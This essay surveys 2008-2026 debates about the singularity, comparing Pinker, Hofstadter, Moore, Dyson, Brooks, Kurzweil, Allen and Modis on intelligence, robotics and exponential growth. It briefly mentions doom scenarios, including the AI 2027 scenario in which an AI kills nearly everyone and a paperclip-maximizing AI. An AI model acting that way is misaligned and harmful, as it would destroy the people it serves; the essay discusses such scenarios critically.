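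Pinker's "better and better gadgets" don't exclude a singularity, because one of them could be a program that does AI research. It wouldn't have to drive, babysit or give sound advice on world government. If it could improve itself, Good's feedback loop could start, and this argument doesn't depend on a concept of general intelligence. The basketball example and the Superman analogy don't help to answer the hard question of whether such a loop would speed up or run into limits.

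### Pinker's position in 2026

In the fall of 2026, Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate about the danger that AI will destroy humanity. He wrote in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) that he declined because such debates are a spectator sport. He stood by his claim that most of the "doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

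According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The dangers he took seriously were bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. These are much more alarming than the examples he gave in 2022, which were unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception. He wanted careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

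His view of intelligence is the same as in 2022. Alexander quoted the letter's first argument, that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He replied that none of this matters if each generation of models keeps improving on the last. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that at some point a successor will be more intelligent than people. He also cited a 2017 parody to mock the idea that one thing can't have more of a quality than another if that quality has many dimensions. The parody argues that machines can never be larger than humans because "large" might mean tall, heavy or wide, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

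Alexander also cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variance in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Pinker's comparison with cars already contains a reply. A single factor can appear because companies with more money build models that are better at everything, and it doesn't reveal a mechanism called intelligence. But if abilities have risen together for years, a forecaster can reasonably expect the next model to be better at most things, whatever the cause. Alexander accepted that progress will level off eventually and said only that nobody has a good argument for placing the limit just below human level. That is a more modest claim than an intelligence explosion, which also requires progress to speed up.

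In November, Pinker (2026) published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opened with AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario co-written by Alexander in which an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Pinker observed that 2027, which its authors had called the most likely year when they published, was about six weeks away. He added that their median dates were somewhat later. This matters because the most likely single year can still be quite unlikely, so an uneventful 2027 would count only a little against a forecast with a later median. Four days after the essay, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, an episode of a podcast by the science writer Michael Shermer (2026), Pinker again asked what "superintelligence" means and whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

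Pinker's disagreement with Alexander is about extinction, and someone could reject predictions of extinction while still expecting superhuman machines within a few years. Pinker has changed his views a lot on what language models can do and somewhat on how dangerous they are, but hardly at all on superintelligence, which is the question relevant to the singularity.

### Hofstadter's two centuries

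Hofstadter objected in 2008 that minds are too complex for a singularity to come within a couple of centuries, but he never thought the idea meaningless. He told Zorpette and Horgan that if a singularity did come, its effects would be enormous, because humans would no longer be the highest form of sentient being on the planet. He had been harsher in a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, in which he described the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as a blend of solid and crazy ideas, mixed so thoroughly that a reader could hardly separate them.

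His estimate came from long experience with computers. He learned to program at fifteen, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he came to think of AI as the art of making rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. One of his favorite test problems shows what he meant by fluid. If ABC changes to ABD, what does XYZ change to? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after Z, so a rigid program gets stuck. A person may see that the alphabet can be read backward from Z, change the first letter instead of the last, and answer WYZ.

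The step from "minds are very complex" to "more than two centuries" is weak because, like Horgan's objection, it assumes that engineers have to understand or copy the brain. Also, a problem that nobody knows how to solve seems far from solved even when the solution is close. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a comment on *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), in which Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away. Yudkowsky wrote that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. When powered flight and atomic energy were five years away, they still looked fifty years away or impossible. In 2022, Aaronson took a year's leave from quantum computing to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

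### Hofstadter's reversal

In June 2023 the podcast host Amy Jo Kim asked Douglas Hofstadter what he made of recent AI (*Doug Hofstadter*). He said that some of his "most core beliefs about the world" were collapsing. He thought machines still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but that they might very soon be far more intelligent. Humanity would then be a small phenomenon beside something as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Part of him thought this might happen in five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea. He said such a change might be acceptable over hundreds of years, but he expected it to take only a few years, which terrified him. He thought about it almost all the time, and it depressed him.

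Hofstadter was describing a singularity as the term was defined in 2008. He had cut his estimate from more than two hundred years to perhaps five or twenty. His version is closest to Vinge's, in which there are minds that people can't comprehend. He didn't mention machines that design better machines.

Hofstadter named the systems that had changed his mind. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and later programs beat some of the best players of Go. Then machines became good at translation, answering difficult questions in ordinary language, and even writing poetry. Chess can't have been decisive by itself, since Kasparov lost in 1997 and Hofstadter was still talking about centuries in 2008. He stressed to Kim that machines were reaching supposedly unreachable goals at an accelerating pace, and he also stressed ChatGPT and GPT-4's command of language.

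Language mattered so much to Hofstadter because of a theory he had held for decades. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random. Some were funny and a few seemed to make sense, which led him to ask what his own sentences had that these lacked. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. The words in his program didn't do this, but he now thought ChatGPT's mostly did, despite blunders such as a supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (if n is 1, the number is 4). He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. Each of these steps is open to dispute, and the last is especially doubtful. But a singularity doesn't depend on machines being conscious, because machines that outperform people at science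 would change the world whether or not they felt anything.

The design of the models also surprised Hofstadter. They are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. His books treat loops, in which a system refers back to itself, as central to the self, and he would never have expected deep thinking from a network without them. He took the models' success as a sign that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had believed.

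Hofstadter may concede too much with that inference. Readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a 2023 post that drew attention to the interview, pointed out that a language model produces its answer piece by piece and takes each new piece as input for the next pass, so the whole process contains a loop even though a single pass does not. They disagreed about how much information carries over between passes. Some compared the process to a person who thinks by writing notes and rereading them, with most of the work behind each note lost. Others replied that the model rereads nearly everything it has written and could reconstruct what it needs. Either way, GPT-4 is weaker evidence against Hofstadter's theory of loops than he supposed. It remains strong evidence against his timetable, which depended on what machines could do, not how they did it.

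The change was also less sudden than it looked. According to the same post, Hofstadter had voiced such fears privately since at least 2014, even while publicly criticizing GPT-2 and GPT-3. Aaronson reported that in the 2022 email discussions Hofstadter, like Pinker, Davis and Marcus, was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but was already terrified of what its successors would do.

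Hofstadter didn't become an admirer of the technology either. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his July 2023 warning against treating systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world. If people made that mistake often enough, he wrote, it would undermine the idea of truth on which human society rests. This fits awkwardly with his theory of meaning, since words that track the world well enough to have meaning ought to be fairly good guides to it, though they could still be far from perfectly reliable. He had also told Kim that the systems still produced nonsense.

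### What counted as evidence

Hofstadter and Pinker drew different conclusions from the same successes in AI, mostly because they had made different kinds of claims. Hofstadter had thought certain things would be beyond computers for a very long time, so each success counted against his estimate, and after enough of them he gave it up. Pinker's doubt came to be about the concept of general intelligence, and better performance alone couldn't refute it. In 2022 he admitted to Aaronson that large networks had refuted his intuitions, but he added that this shouldn't be confused with a path toward omniscience. Even if every new model avoided the last one's blunders, he wrote, it wouldn't show that AI was approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is".

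Aaronson compared the difference between such people to the start of the pandemic. A person in "February 2020 mode" sees an alarming trend, finds the conclusion absurd, and looks for the mistake in the argument, while a person in "March 2020 mode" accepts the trend and asks why nobody prepared. A single example can move someone from one mode to the other. Pinker disliked the comparison with infections because it assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can grow exponentially. The comparison describes fairly well how Hofstadter's opinion changed, but it doesn't establish which mode is right about AI, and Aaronson noted that many alarming trends do fizzle out.

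Hofstadter's new dates also deserve caution. They rest on the same intuition that was badly wrong in 2008, and he offered no calculation for either five years or twenty. His reversal is good evidence that progress in language surprised someone who had thought about the problem for half a century, but much weaker evidence about when such surprises will end.

Some of Pinker's claims are testable. He wrote in Aaronson's July post that AI's successes came from ingenuity "specifically directed at the problem", not from building a system with a high IQ. Alexander replies that the same models have improved at translation, sonnets and political forecasting together, often without special training in any of them. The evidence favors Alexander on this point. Pinker's claim that faster scientists won't make science equally fast has held up better, but it would be weaker if AI began to shorten the wait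 for new drugs as much as it has for new proofs.

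## Gordon Moore and Esther Dyson on bodies and biology

In his 2008 answer, part of the special report by Zorpette and Horgan, Gordon Moore called himself a skeptic about the singularity and admitted, "I don't know why I feel that way". He then said that evolution had given people much more than intellect, such as fingers they can manipulate. He didn't see how machines would close that gap, "even if we get them so they're intellectually more capable than humans". Esther Dyson also looked beyond intellect, but she focused on biology in her one-sentence answer.

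### Moore and the human hand

A hunch without reasons can still be good evidence if it comes from someone who has often made similar judgments and learned whether they were right. Moore had that experience with chips, but not with robots or minds. His skepticism is of some interest because so many believers in the singularity relied on the law named after him, but it is weak evidence that they are wrong.

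Robotics offers a better reason than the one Moore gave. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do fairly well on intelligence tests, which adults find hard, but could not match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had evolved only recently. People find walking and grasping easy because they inherit these abilities.

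The board game Go shows how far apart the two kinds of ability can be. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV* (2018), recalled a remark that a cup of coffee supported Lee while 200 engineers supported AlphaGo. People kept its software running, fed it Lee's moves and put its stones on the board. Brooks called the program "a super basket case".

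An intelligence explosion could therefore begin without AI having hands, because a program that writes better AI programs needs computers and electricity, and people already provide both. Moore's objection is stronger against the loop in which AI improves chips, because somebody has to build the chips. Suppose a new generation of chips takes a year to design and another year to build and test. Machines that design a thousand times faster would finish the design in about nine hours, but building and testing would still take a year, so the whole cycle would be only about twice as fast.

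A wider transformation of the economy needs even more physical work. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month couldn't come true if people had to do the building, since a new worker takes some eighteen years to grow up. But machines that had only intellect could still help design better robots and direct the manual work of several billion people, who might become much more productive with better instructions. Moore's point is a good reason to expect the physical changes to come later and more slowly than the intellectual ones, but not to think they will never come.

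In the same issue, Vinge addressed this kind of question with an image from Hanson, in which the tasks only people can do are land and machines are rising water. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the 20th century it had become an archipelago, and Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe. Moore had picked one of the tasks that are harder for machines, but he gave no reason why they would never be able to do it.

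Moore died in March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, so nobody can ask him whether recent AI would have changed his mind. Better language models alone would not necessarily have changed it, because he had already allowed for machines with superior intellects. A robot that could do a child's chores in any house would have challenged his view more directly.

### Dyson's singularity from biology

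Dyson's whole answer in 2008 was, "The singularity I'm interested in will come from biology rather than machines." She may have meant that people will make themselves more intelligent by changing their brains, or that biotechnology will transform life and health without producing greater intelligence, which would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense. "Interested in" may also describe her priorities more than her expectations about machines.

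Dyson acted on her interest in biology. She was among the first ten volunteers for the Personal Genome Project, which put her complete genome online, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Internet Pioneer Esther Dyson Speaks with Lee Rainie* (2024). Her Health Evolution profile lists the genetic-testing company 23andMe among her investments. She wasn't hostile to the singularity movement either, since KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) listed her in the lineup for that October's meeting. These sources don't explain how she thought biology would bring about a singularity.

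She wrote at more length seven years later, when the website Edge asked its contributors about machines that think. In *Thinking Aloud About Thinking Machines*, Dyson (2015) contrasted artificial intelligence with artificial life. She described AI as smart, complicated and generally predictable by another computer, and artificial life as unpredictable, with mistakes that are mostly errors but sometimes show "flashes of genius or stunning luck". She asked what would come of combining the two, and whether machines would need an electronic version of hormones or psychoactive drugs to make creative leaps.

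In this essay biology contributes something to a machine, which is hard to reconcile with "rather than machines". She may have changed her mind or been exploring a different question. Her contrast has also become less clear since 2015. Language models run on ordinary computers and have no hormones, yet even their makers can't foresee many of their mistakes. AI models have also found proofs that mathematicians had looked for without success. It seems much more likely that creative leaps don't require body chemistry than that such proofs don't require creative leaps.

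Dyson also wondered what an "immortal, singularity-level intelligence" would want. She thought that facing death defines much of what people are. She asked whether an immortal machine would have any instinct to share, or to reproduce when it could simply grow. She also asked whether it would be lazy because it could always do things later, or so afraid of lasting regret that it did nothing. These questions concern life after a singularity more than whether one will happen.

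### Dyson on human limits

By the mid-2020s, Dyson was writing about biology mostly as a limit. In an opinion column for The Information, she called humans "analog, chemical beings, with emotions and feelings" who think more slowly than machines but act too fast. She thought people were still in control and should use AI instead of competing with it. Dyson (2025) drew on the column in an essay about life in 2035, and wrote that people's deepest motive is the need to be needed by other humans.

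*A note from Unity Stoakes* contains a long interview with Esther Dyson from December 2025. Dyson said that AI can move "infinitely fast" while humans can't, and that it is dangerous to scale up computation and decisions when nobody can scale up wisdom. She considered it a good thing that the human body is finite, and found the prospect of immortality for a small, rich group disturbing. She also called the AI boom a bubble, meaning that prices and expectations had run ahead of the technology's real value, not that the technology was fake.

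Dyson's argument works with any large difference in speed, even though AI needs chips and power and an agent can spend hours on a hard task. If AI systems produce a thousand decisions in the time a committee needs to check one, the committee has to let most of them through or hold nearly everything up.

Her health work is closer to this concern with limits than to the enhancement of brains. For ten years she funded Wellville, a nonprofit that advised five small American communities on issues such as maternal care and diabetes. She told Stoakes that AI should take over much of what doctors do, especially diagnosis, but shouldn't replace nurses, caregivers and others who help people by building relationships with them.

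Her talks of April and June 2026, summarized in CEOInterviews' *Esther Dyson on business models*, cover the same themes. She warned an MIT audience against confusing what people can measure with what is valuable. Her book on the subject, *In Defense of Limits*, is due from MIT Press in March 2027. She told Stoakes, "I do not want to predict the future. I want to influence it." Her views are mostly about how people should live with AI and should not be read as a forecast.

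### What a biological route would require

Vinge's version of a biological singularity is more definite than Dyson's. His 2008 list of routes included a "Biomedical Scenario", in which people directly increase their intelligence by improving how their brains work. Computers would help only indirectly, by analyzing biological data. He thought drugs for the intellect might soon become a bigger issue than drugs for athletes.

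Even some strong critics of the singularity accepted part of this. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that claims about copying minds into computers were "pretty much crap", but that drugs, implants and perhaps genetic engineering could do a lot to improve the brain's performance. Predicting such improvement is a much weaker claim than predicting superhuman intelligence.

By 2008, Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh had shown that monkeys with chips in the motor cortex could learn to control robotic arms. Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California, whose team built chips that mimicked the firing of tissue involved in memory, suggested that people might one day load expertise into their brains instantly. Schwartz objected that nobody knew how the brain encodes memories. Surgeons also had to insert the electrodes through holes in the skull, which risked infection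 and brain damage. Implants have since allowed some paralyzed people to type and speak through a computer, but these devices restore lost abilities and don't improve anyone's mind.

Evidence for a biological singularity would have to begin with a treatment that made healthy, rested adults better at difficult work such as research. A randomized trial, preferably double-blind, could establish this. The benefit would have to last, and it would have to take the best people beyond anything humans had done before, because Vinge's singularity depends on minds outside the human range. If those people then found the next treatment sooner than ordinary scientists would have, they would create a feedback loop like the one Good described for machines.

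Such a loop would probably be slow. Children with edited genes would need about 25 years to grow up and become researchers, so even if the first were born today, only two full rounds would fit before 2100. Drugs and implants for adults could go faster, but trials still take years, whereas AI companies release several new models a year. Biological enhancement could still be possible and important, but it is unlikely to advance faster than AI.

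The two routes may also be hard to tell apart. If an AI system invents a drug that makes people more intelligent, the result is biological, but a machine made the key discovery. The evidence would clearly favor "biology rather than machines" only if the first superhuman minds were people enhanced mainly through human research.

### Brooks and the gradual singularity

Rodney Brooks combined parts of Moore's and Dyson's answers in his 2008 essay. Like Moore, he thought bodies mattered, and he expected people to add sensors and prostheses to their own. But he also considered people machines made of biomolecules, so he thought engineers could in principle build something equally intelligent out of silicon and steel.

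Brooks did not expect a sudden "big bang". He thought machines would become more intelligent one generation after another, under ordinary economic and social pressures, and that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". This is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion than it sounds, because something that doubles every year grows gradually but is about a thousand times larger after a decade. To rule out an explosion, Brooks would have needed to show that the period would be long.

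Brooks allowed that people might not notice a singularity. He half-seriously suggested that an AGI might already exist on Google's servers, and at a conference in 2007 he asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had seen anything unexpected emerge in its network. It hadn't. Vinge agreed that people might argue about whether a singularity had happened, especially if the superhuman entity consisted of humanity and its networks and databases.

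Brooks did not expect machines with humanlike cognition and consciousness before 2030, which is now just over three years away. The part about cognition looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2008, but the whole claim may never be settled because it also covers consciousness.

### Four childhood abilities in 2026

The most useful part of Brooks's essay is his list of four abilities that any AGI would need. Two of them were old goals of his. Around 2005, Spinney reported in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* that Brooks wanted to achieve the dexterity of a 6-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. In 2018, Brooks described all four abilities again, with harder examples.

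| Ability | Examples from 2008 | Examples from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition of a 2-year-old | Sees that an unfamiliar kind of shoe is a shoe | Sees that a rock can serve as a chair, and recognizes giraffes after one picture |
| Language of a 4-year-old | Copes with idioms, accents, noise and unfinished sentences | Follows who is speaking to whom in a group |
| Dexterity of a 6-year-old | Ties shoelaces, picks up playing cards, handles unseen objects in a pocket | Uses chopsticks, cuts vegetables, safely picks up a cat |
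| Social understanding of an 8-year-old | Knows that a mother still thinks her chocolate is in the drawer after someone secretly took it | Works out what people want from what they do, and offers help |

Brooks didn't want anyone to turn the list into a set of tests. He distinguished performance, or success at a particular task, from competence, the general ability people assume lies behind it. In a Scientific American interview that MIT News quotes, he said that seeing a robot do one thing "fools us into thinking" it has a human's general competence. The distinction is sensible, since a robot that ties one shoe may be unable to tie another. But it makes his standard hard to apply, because a critic can always call the latest success mere performance. A fair compromise is to ask whether a system copes with many cases that nobody prepared it for.

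By that standard, AI has come closest in language. Current models handle idioms, errors and unfinished sentences, and they can hold spoken conversations. Their written language is far beyond a 4-year-old's. A noisy family dinner is harder because the listener has to use glances and gestures to work out who is talking to whom, and a machine that writes well can't necessarily do this.

Object recognition is nearly as far along. Models that take images as input can name unfamiliar shoes and odd chairs, and can explain why a flat rock would make a good seat. Brooks's giraffe is a harder case, because a child can remember the animal for life after seeing one picture, while a model has usually learned from an enormous number of images. A model can use one new picture during a conversation, but it typically won't retain what it learned unless engineers store the picture or retrain the model. Machines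 therefore have most of the ability Brooks wanted, though they don't acquire it as a child does, and for practical purposes the ability matters more than how it was acquired.

The usual test of social understanding involves a false belief, as in the chocolate example. Language models began to pass written versions around 2023, but early models could fail when researchers changed a detail, such as by making the container transparent. Those failures support Brooks's distinction between performance and competence. Later models reason much better about written situations, but an 8-year-old also watches people move around a room and notices who needs help, which requires continuous attention to the physical world.

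Dexterity remains the weakest of the four. Brooks wrote in 2008 that robots could do at most one of his manual tasks, and only with a specific object. Ten years later he knew of none that could do any of them in a new place with new objects. But in 2024 a two-armed robot at Google DeepMind tied shoelaces after training on thousands of human demonstrations. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it didn't always succeed. Robots have probably improved further in 2026, but these results still fall far short of a 6-year-old, who can do everything on Brooks's list in almost any house.

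In *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile, Fernholz reports that Brooks thinks Silicon Valley's current humanoid craze is doomed to fail. In his 2008 essay, Brooks saw no reason why humanoids with agile legs and dexterous hands shouldn't exist by the middle of the century. These views are compatible, because the technology could disappoint its first investors and still arrive within 25 years.

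The uneven results support Moore's separation of intellect from the body and count against Brooks's claim that an AGI would need all four abilities. Machines learned to write, prove theorems and program before they could reliably clear a table. If AI research can continue mainly through writing, mathematics and programming, an intelligence explosion may come first and produce a robot with a child's dexterity.

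## Ray Kurzweil and Paul Allen on exponential progress

Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in 2045, has explained his reasons at book length, whereas Gordon Moore could not explain why he doubted it. Kurzweil's argument rests on trends that anyone can check, mainly how much computing a dollar buys. Two of his best-known critics, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the physicist Theodore Modis, agreed that computers had improved exponentially for decades. Allen doubted that faster computers would soon lead to intelligent ones, and Modis doubted that the growth would stay exponential.

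### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from a mistake that he thinks most forecasters make. Any exponential curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so people who judge by the last few years expect the next fifty to bring change at the same speed. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, proposed a general rule about how technology really develops:

1. Engineers use the best tools of one stage to build the next, so each stage takes less time than the last.
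2. The speed of a technology, and what it delivers per dollar, therefore grow exponentially.
3. Cheaper technology attracts more money and people, so the growth rate itself rises.
4. Each particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually runs out of room for improvement.
5. A new method then takes over, and the exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which plots how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five successive technologies: mechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors, and chips with many transistors. Moore's law describes only the last. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966,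 and every year by 2001.

The chart is a good answer to one objection. The chip industry's plan, which Nordmann stressed, can't be the whole explanation for the growth, because computing improved exponentially for half a century before there was a chip industry. The fifth step is less secure, because a new technology has taken over only four times and nobody can tell from the chart whether another is on its way. Gordon Bell had the same worry in 2008.

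Kurzweil applies the law far beyond computers, to all technology and even to biological evolution, and there the evidence is much weaker. He estimated in 2001 that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. He wrote that the twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and that the next 25 years would bring 100 years' worth at that pace. If he was right, the years from 2001 to 2025 saw four times as much technological change as the whole twentieth century, which began without airplanes, antibiotics or computers. Progress has no agreed unit, but this is very hard to believe outside computing and perhaps a few other fields, such as genome sequencing.

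Kurzweil also charted the major events in the history of life and technology, and the gaps between them shrink steadily toward the present. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, objected in his online book The Technium that the take-off on such a chart will always seem to be "just about now". People remember many recent events and few ancient ones, so someone who drew the chart in 1900 would probably have seen the gaps shrink toward 1900. Kurzweil (2006) answered in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, not to a point of infinity. This clarifies what he meant by the word but doesn't answer Kelly's objection to the chart.

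### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his first date on separate forecasts for hardware and software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, quotes his expectation that both would be ready by the end of the 2020s. Computers would then pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with people and a machine and tries to identify the machine. He expected the hardware to follow from the law of accelerating returns and the software to come from brain science. His reason for the latter was that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he expected good models of the brain to follow closely.

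In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil chose 2045 for the singularity because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The billion-fold threshold is arbitrary, but changing it moves the date little. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times higher delays the singularity by only ten years. The date depends much more on whether the doubling continues.

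Kurzweil has kept both dates. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, notes that they are unchanged in his June 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and he repeated them in a podcast interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025). Such consistency is unusual among AI forecasters. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), the economist John Quiggin reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Many forecasters do keep moving their dates back, but Kurzweil's singularity was forty years away in 2005 and is about nineteen years away now.

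Kurzweil has changed the events he predicts more than the dates he gives for them. In 2025 he told TWiT that AGI means doing what an expert in every field can do, and that AI was "not quite there yet". This is a much harder standard than passing for an ordinary person in conversation, so he could be right about one and wrong about the other. He described 2045 as the year when people will have merged with AI and become a million times smarter, but machines could become vastly more intelligent than people by then without anyone merging with them.

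### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Allen had founded an institute for brain science eight years earlier, so he knew how slow such research can be. Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because people would also have to write the software, which requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

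Such understanding improves unpredictably, and occasionally a new theory forces scientists to reconsider what they thought they had settled. Progress also gets harder, because studying a natural system more deeply requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, which is that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

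The complexity brake is the opposite of Kurzweil's first step, in which every advance makes the next one easier. Both effects can exist at once, since scientists may have better tools and harder problems, and progress depends on which grows faster. In the growth equation that Sandberg discusses, X′ = gX^φ, a complexity brake pushes φ below 1. If g is 0.02 a year and knowledge (X) starts at 1, after fifty years it reaches 2.25 when φ is ½, not far below the 2.7 it reaches when φ is 1. After 500 years, it reaches 36 when φ is ½ and about 22,000 when φ is 1. Fifty years of data might therefore not reveal a brake that would eventually rule out a singularity.

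AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves's article gives too little support for its premises to assess them. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported their argument against duplication, which compares the brain to a bird. A programmer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy still couldn't simulate its flight, because that also requires knowing how the parts work together. This is a good argument against copying brains from a wiring diagram, but a poor example for the larger case, because engineers built airplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird.

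Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument, already made in the book, was that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. The book's chapter of replies to critics, excerpted by the blogger Alan in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, puts the design information in the human genome at 30 to 100 million bytes once repetitions are removed. The brain has about a hundred trillion connections, so even the higher figure allows only one bit for every 125,000 of them, too little to specify each one. The genome must therefore hold rules that a growing brain applies repeatedly, and scientists would need to understand only those rules.

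This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks every circuit in the brain is a separate puzzle, but a weaker one to the complexity brake. Kurzweil's figure limits how much there is to discover, but even a short set of rules can take a very long time to work out. Genes also do nothing outside a living cell, and much of what an adult brain can do comes from experience.

Neither side's account matched what happened next. Allen and Greaves were right about brain science, which still has no detailed theory of how the brain produces thought. But this mattered much less than they expected, because engineers built language models from scratch, without having to explain human cognition. Allen and Greaves had doubted that approach because the AI programs of 2011 were narrow and brittle. Allen died in 2018, two years before GPT-3 was released. Kurzweil came closer on the pace of progress, though he too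 had expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis made a more general objection. He was one of five editorial board members whom a forecasting journal asked to review Kurzweil's book in 2005. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while grass is plentiful, then more slowly, and finally stop. The usual formula for such growth is the logistic function:

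X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when growth reaches half of M, and α sets how steep the curve is. The speed of growth is proportional both to how much has grown and to how much room is left. Early on there is plenty of room, so the curve is almost exactly exponential, but it later flattens into an S shape as it approaches the ceiling.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.35 a year, or about 42 percent annually. In one version it has no limit, and in the other it has a ceiling of 1,000.

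| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 33 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 523 |
| 30 | 36,316 | 973 |

After ten years the curves differ by about 3 percent, which ordinary measurement error would easily hide. After twenty years one is twice as high as the other. A forecaster in year ten can't tell from the data which curve is right, or whether the ceiling is a thousand or a million. The forecaster needs independent knowledge of what will limit the growth.

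Modis also rejected the "knee" that Kurzweil saw in exponential curves, the point where growth seems to take off suddenly. An exponential has no such point. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the apparent knee moves when the height of the graph changes. An apparent upturn in the curve therefore doesn't show that a singularity is close.

He then tried to define the knee as the moment when a process begins to seriously affect society. In his examples of US oil production, world population and Moore's law, this happened when the process had reached 7 to 13 percent of its final ceiling. He concluded that growth can continue at most about fourteenfold after the knee, far too little for a singularity. Computing is a counterexample. Personal computers had already changed office work by 1989, when Intel's new processor had about 1.2 million transistors. By 2012,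 Intel's largest had about 3 billion.

In the chapter excerpted by Alan, Kurzweil wrote that exponential trends do end, but that the limits of computing are too distant to matter. He calculated that a 2.2-pound computer could in principle perform 10^42 calculations a second, ten thousand trillion times as many as all human brains together. He also expected new technologies to replace exhausted ones, so that many small S-curves would add up to a long exponential. Modis replied that a series of S-curves usually lies inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

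The physical limit is a poor guide to what will happen by 2045, because chipmakers could run out of money, electricity or ideas long before they reach it. Modis's mathematics explains why exponential growth has to stop, but it didn't help him predict when or at what level either. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent of people to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, and then to pause for a while. By 2025, about three-quarters of the world's population was online.

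### Moore's law since 2008

Moore agreed that his law would end. Modis quotes him as saying that "no physical thing can continue to change exponentially forever" and placing the end around 2015. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would die no later than 2019. Both expected the end too soon. Nvidia's largest graphics chip in 2008 had 1.4 billion transistors, and its H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. The count doubled every 2.4 years, somewhat slower than the traditional two.

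Modis did worse, expecting the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level, to about 25 billion at most. Apple put 92 billion in a laptop chip in 2023. He was right, however, that the slowdown would be gradual, and transistor counts don't capture all of it. Kurzweil assumed in his 2001 essay that smaller circuits would also run faster, so that computing power would quadruple every two years. Clock speeds have risen little since about 2005, and most gains since then have come from doing more calculations at the same time.

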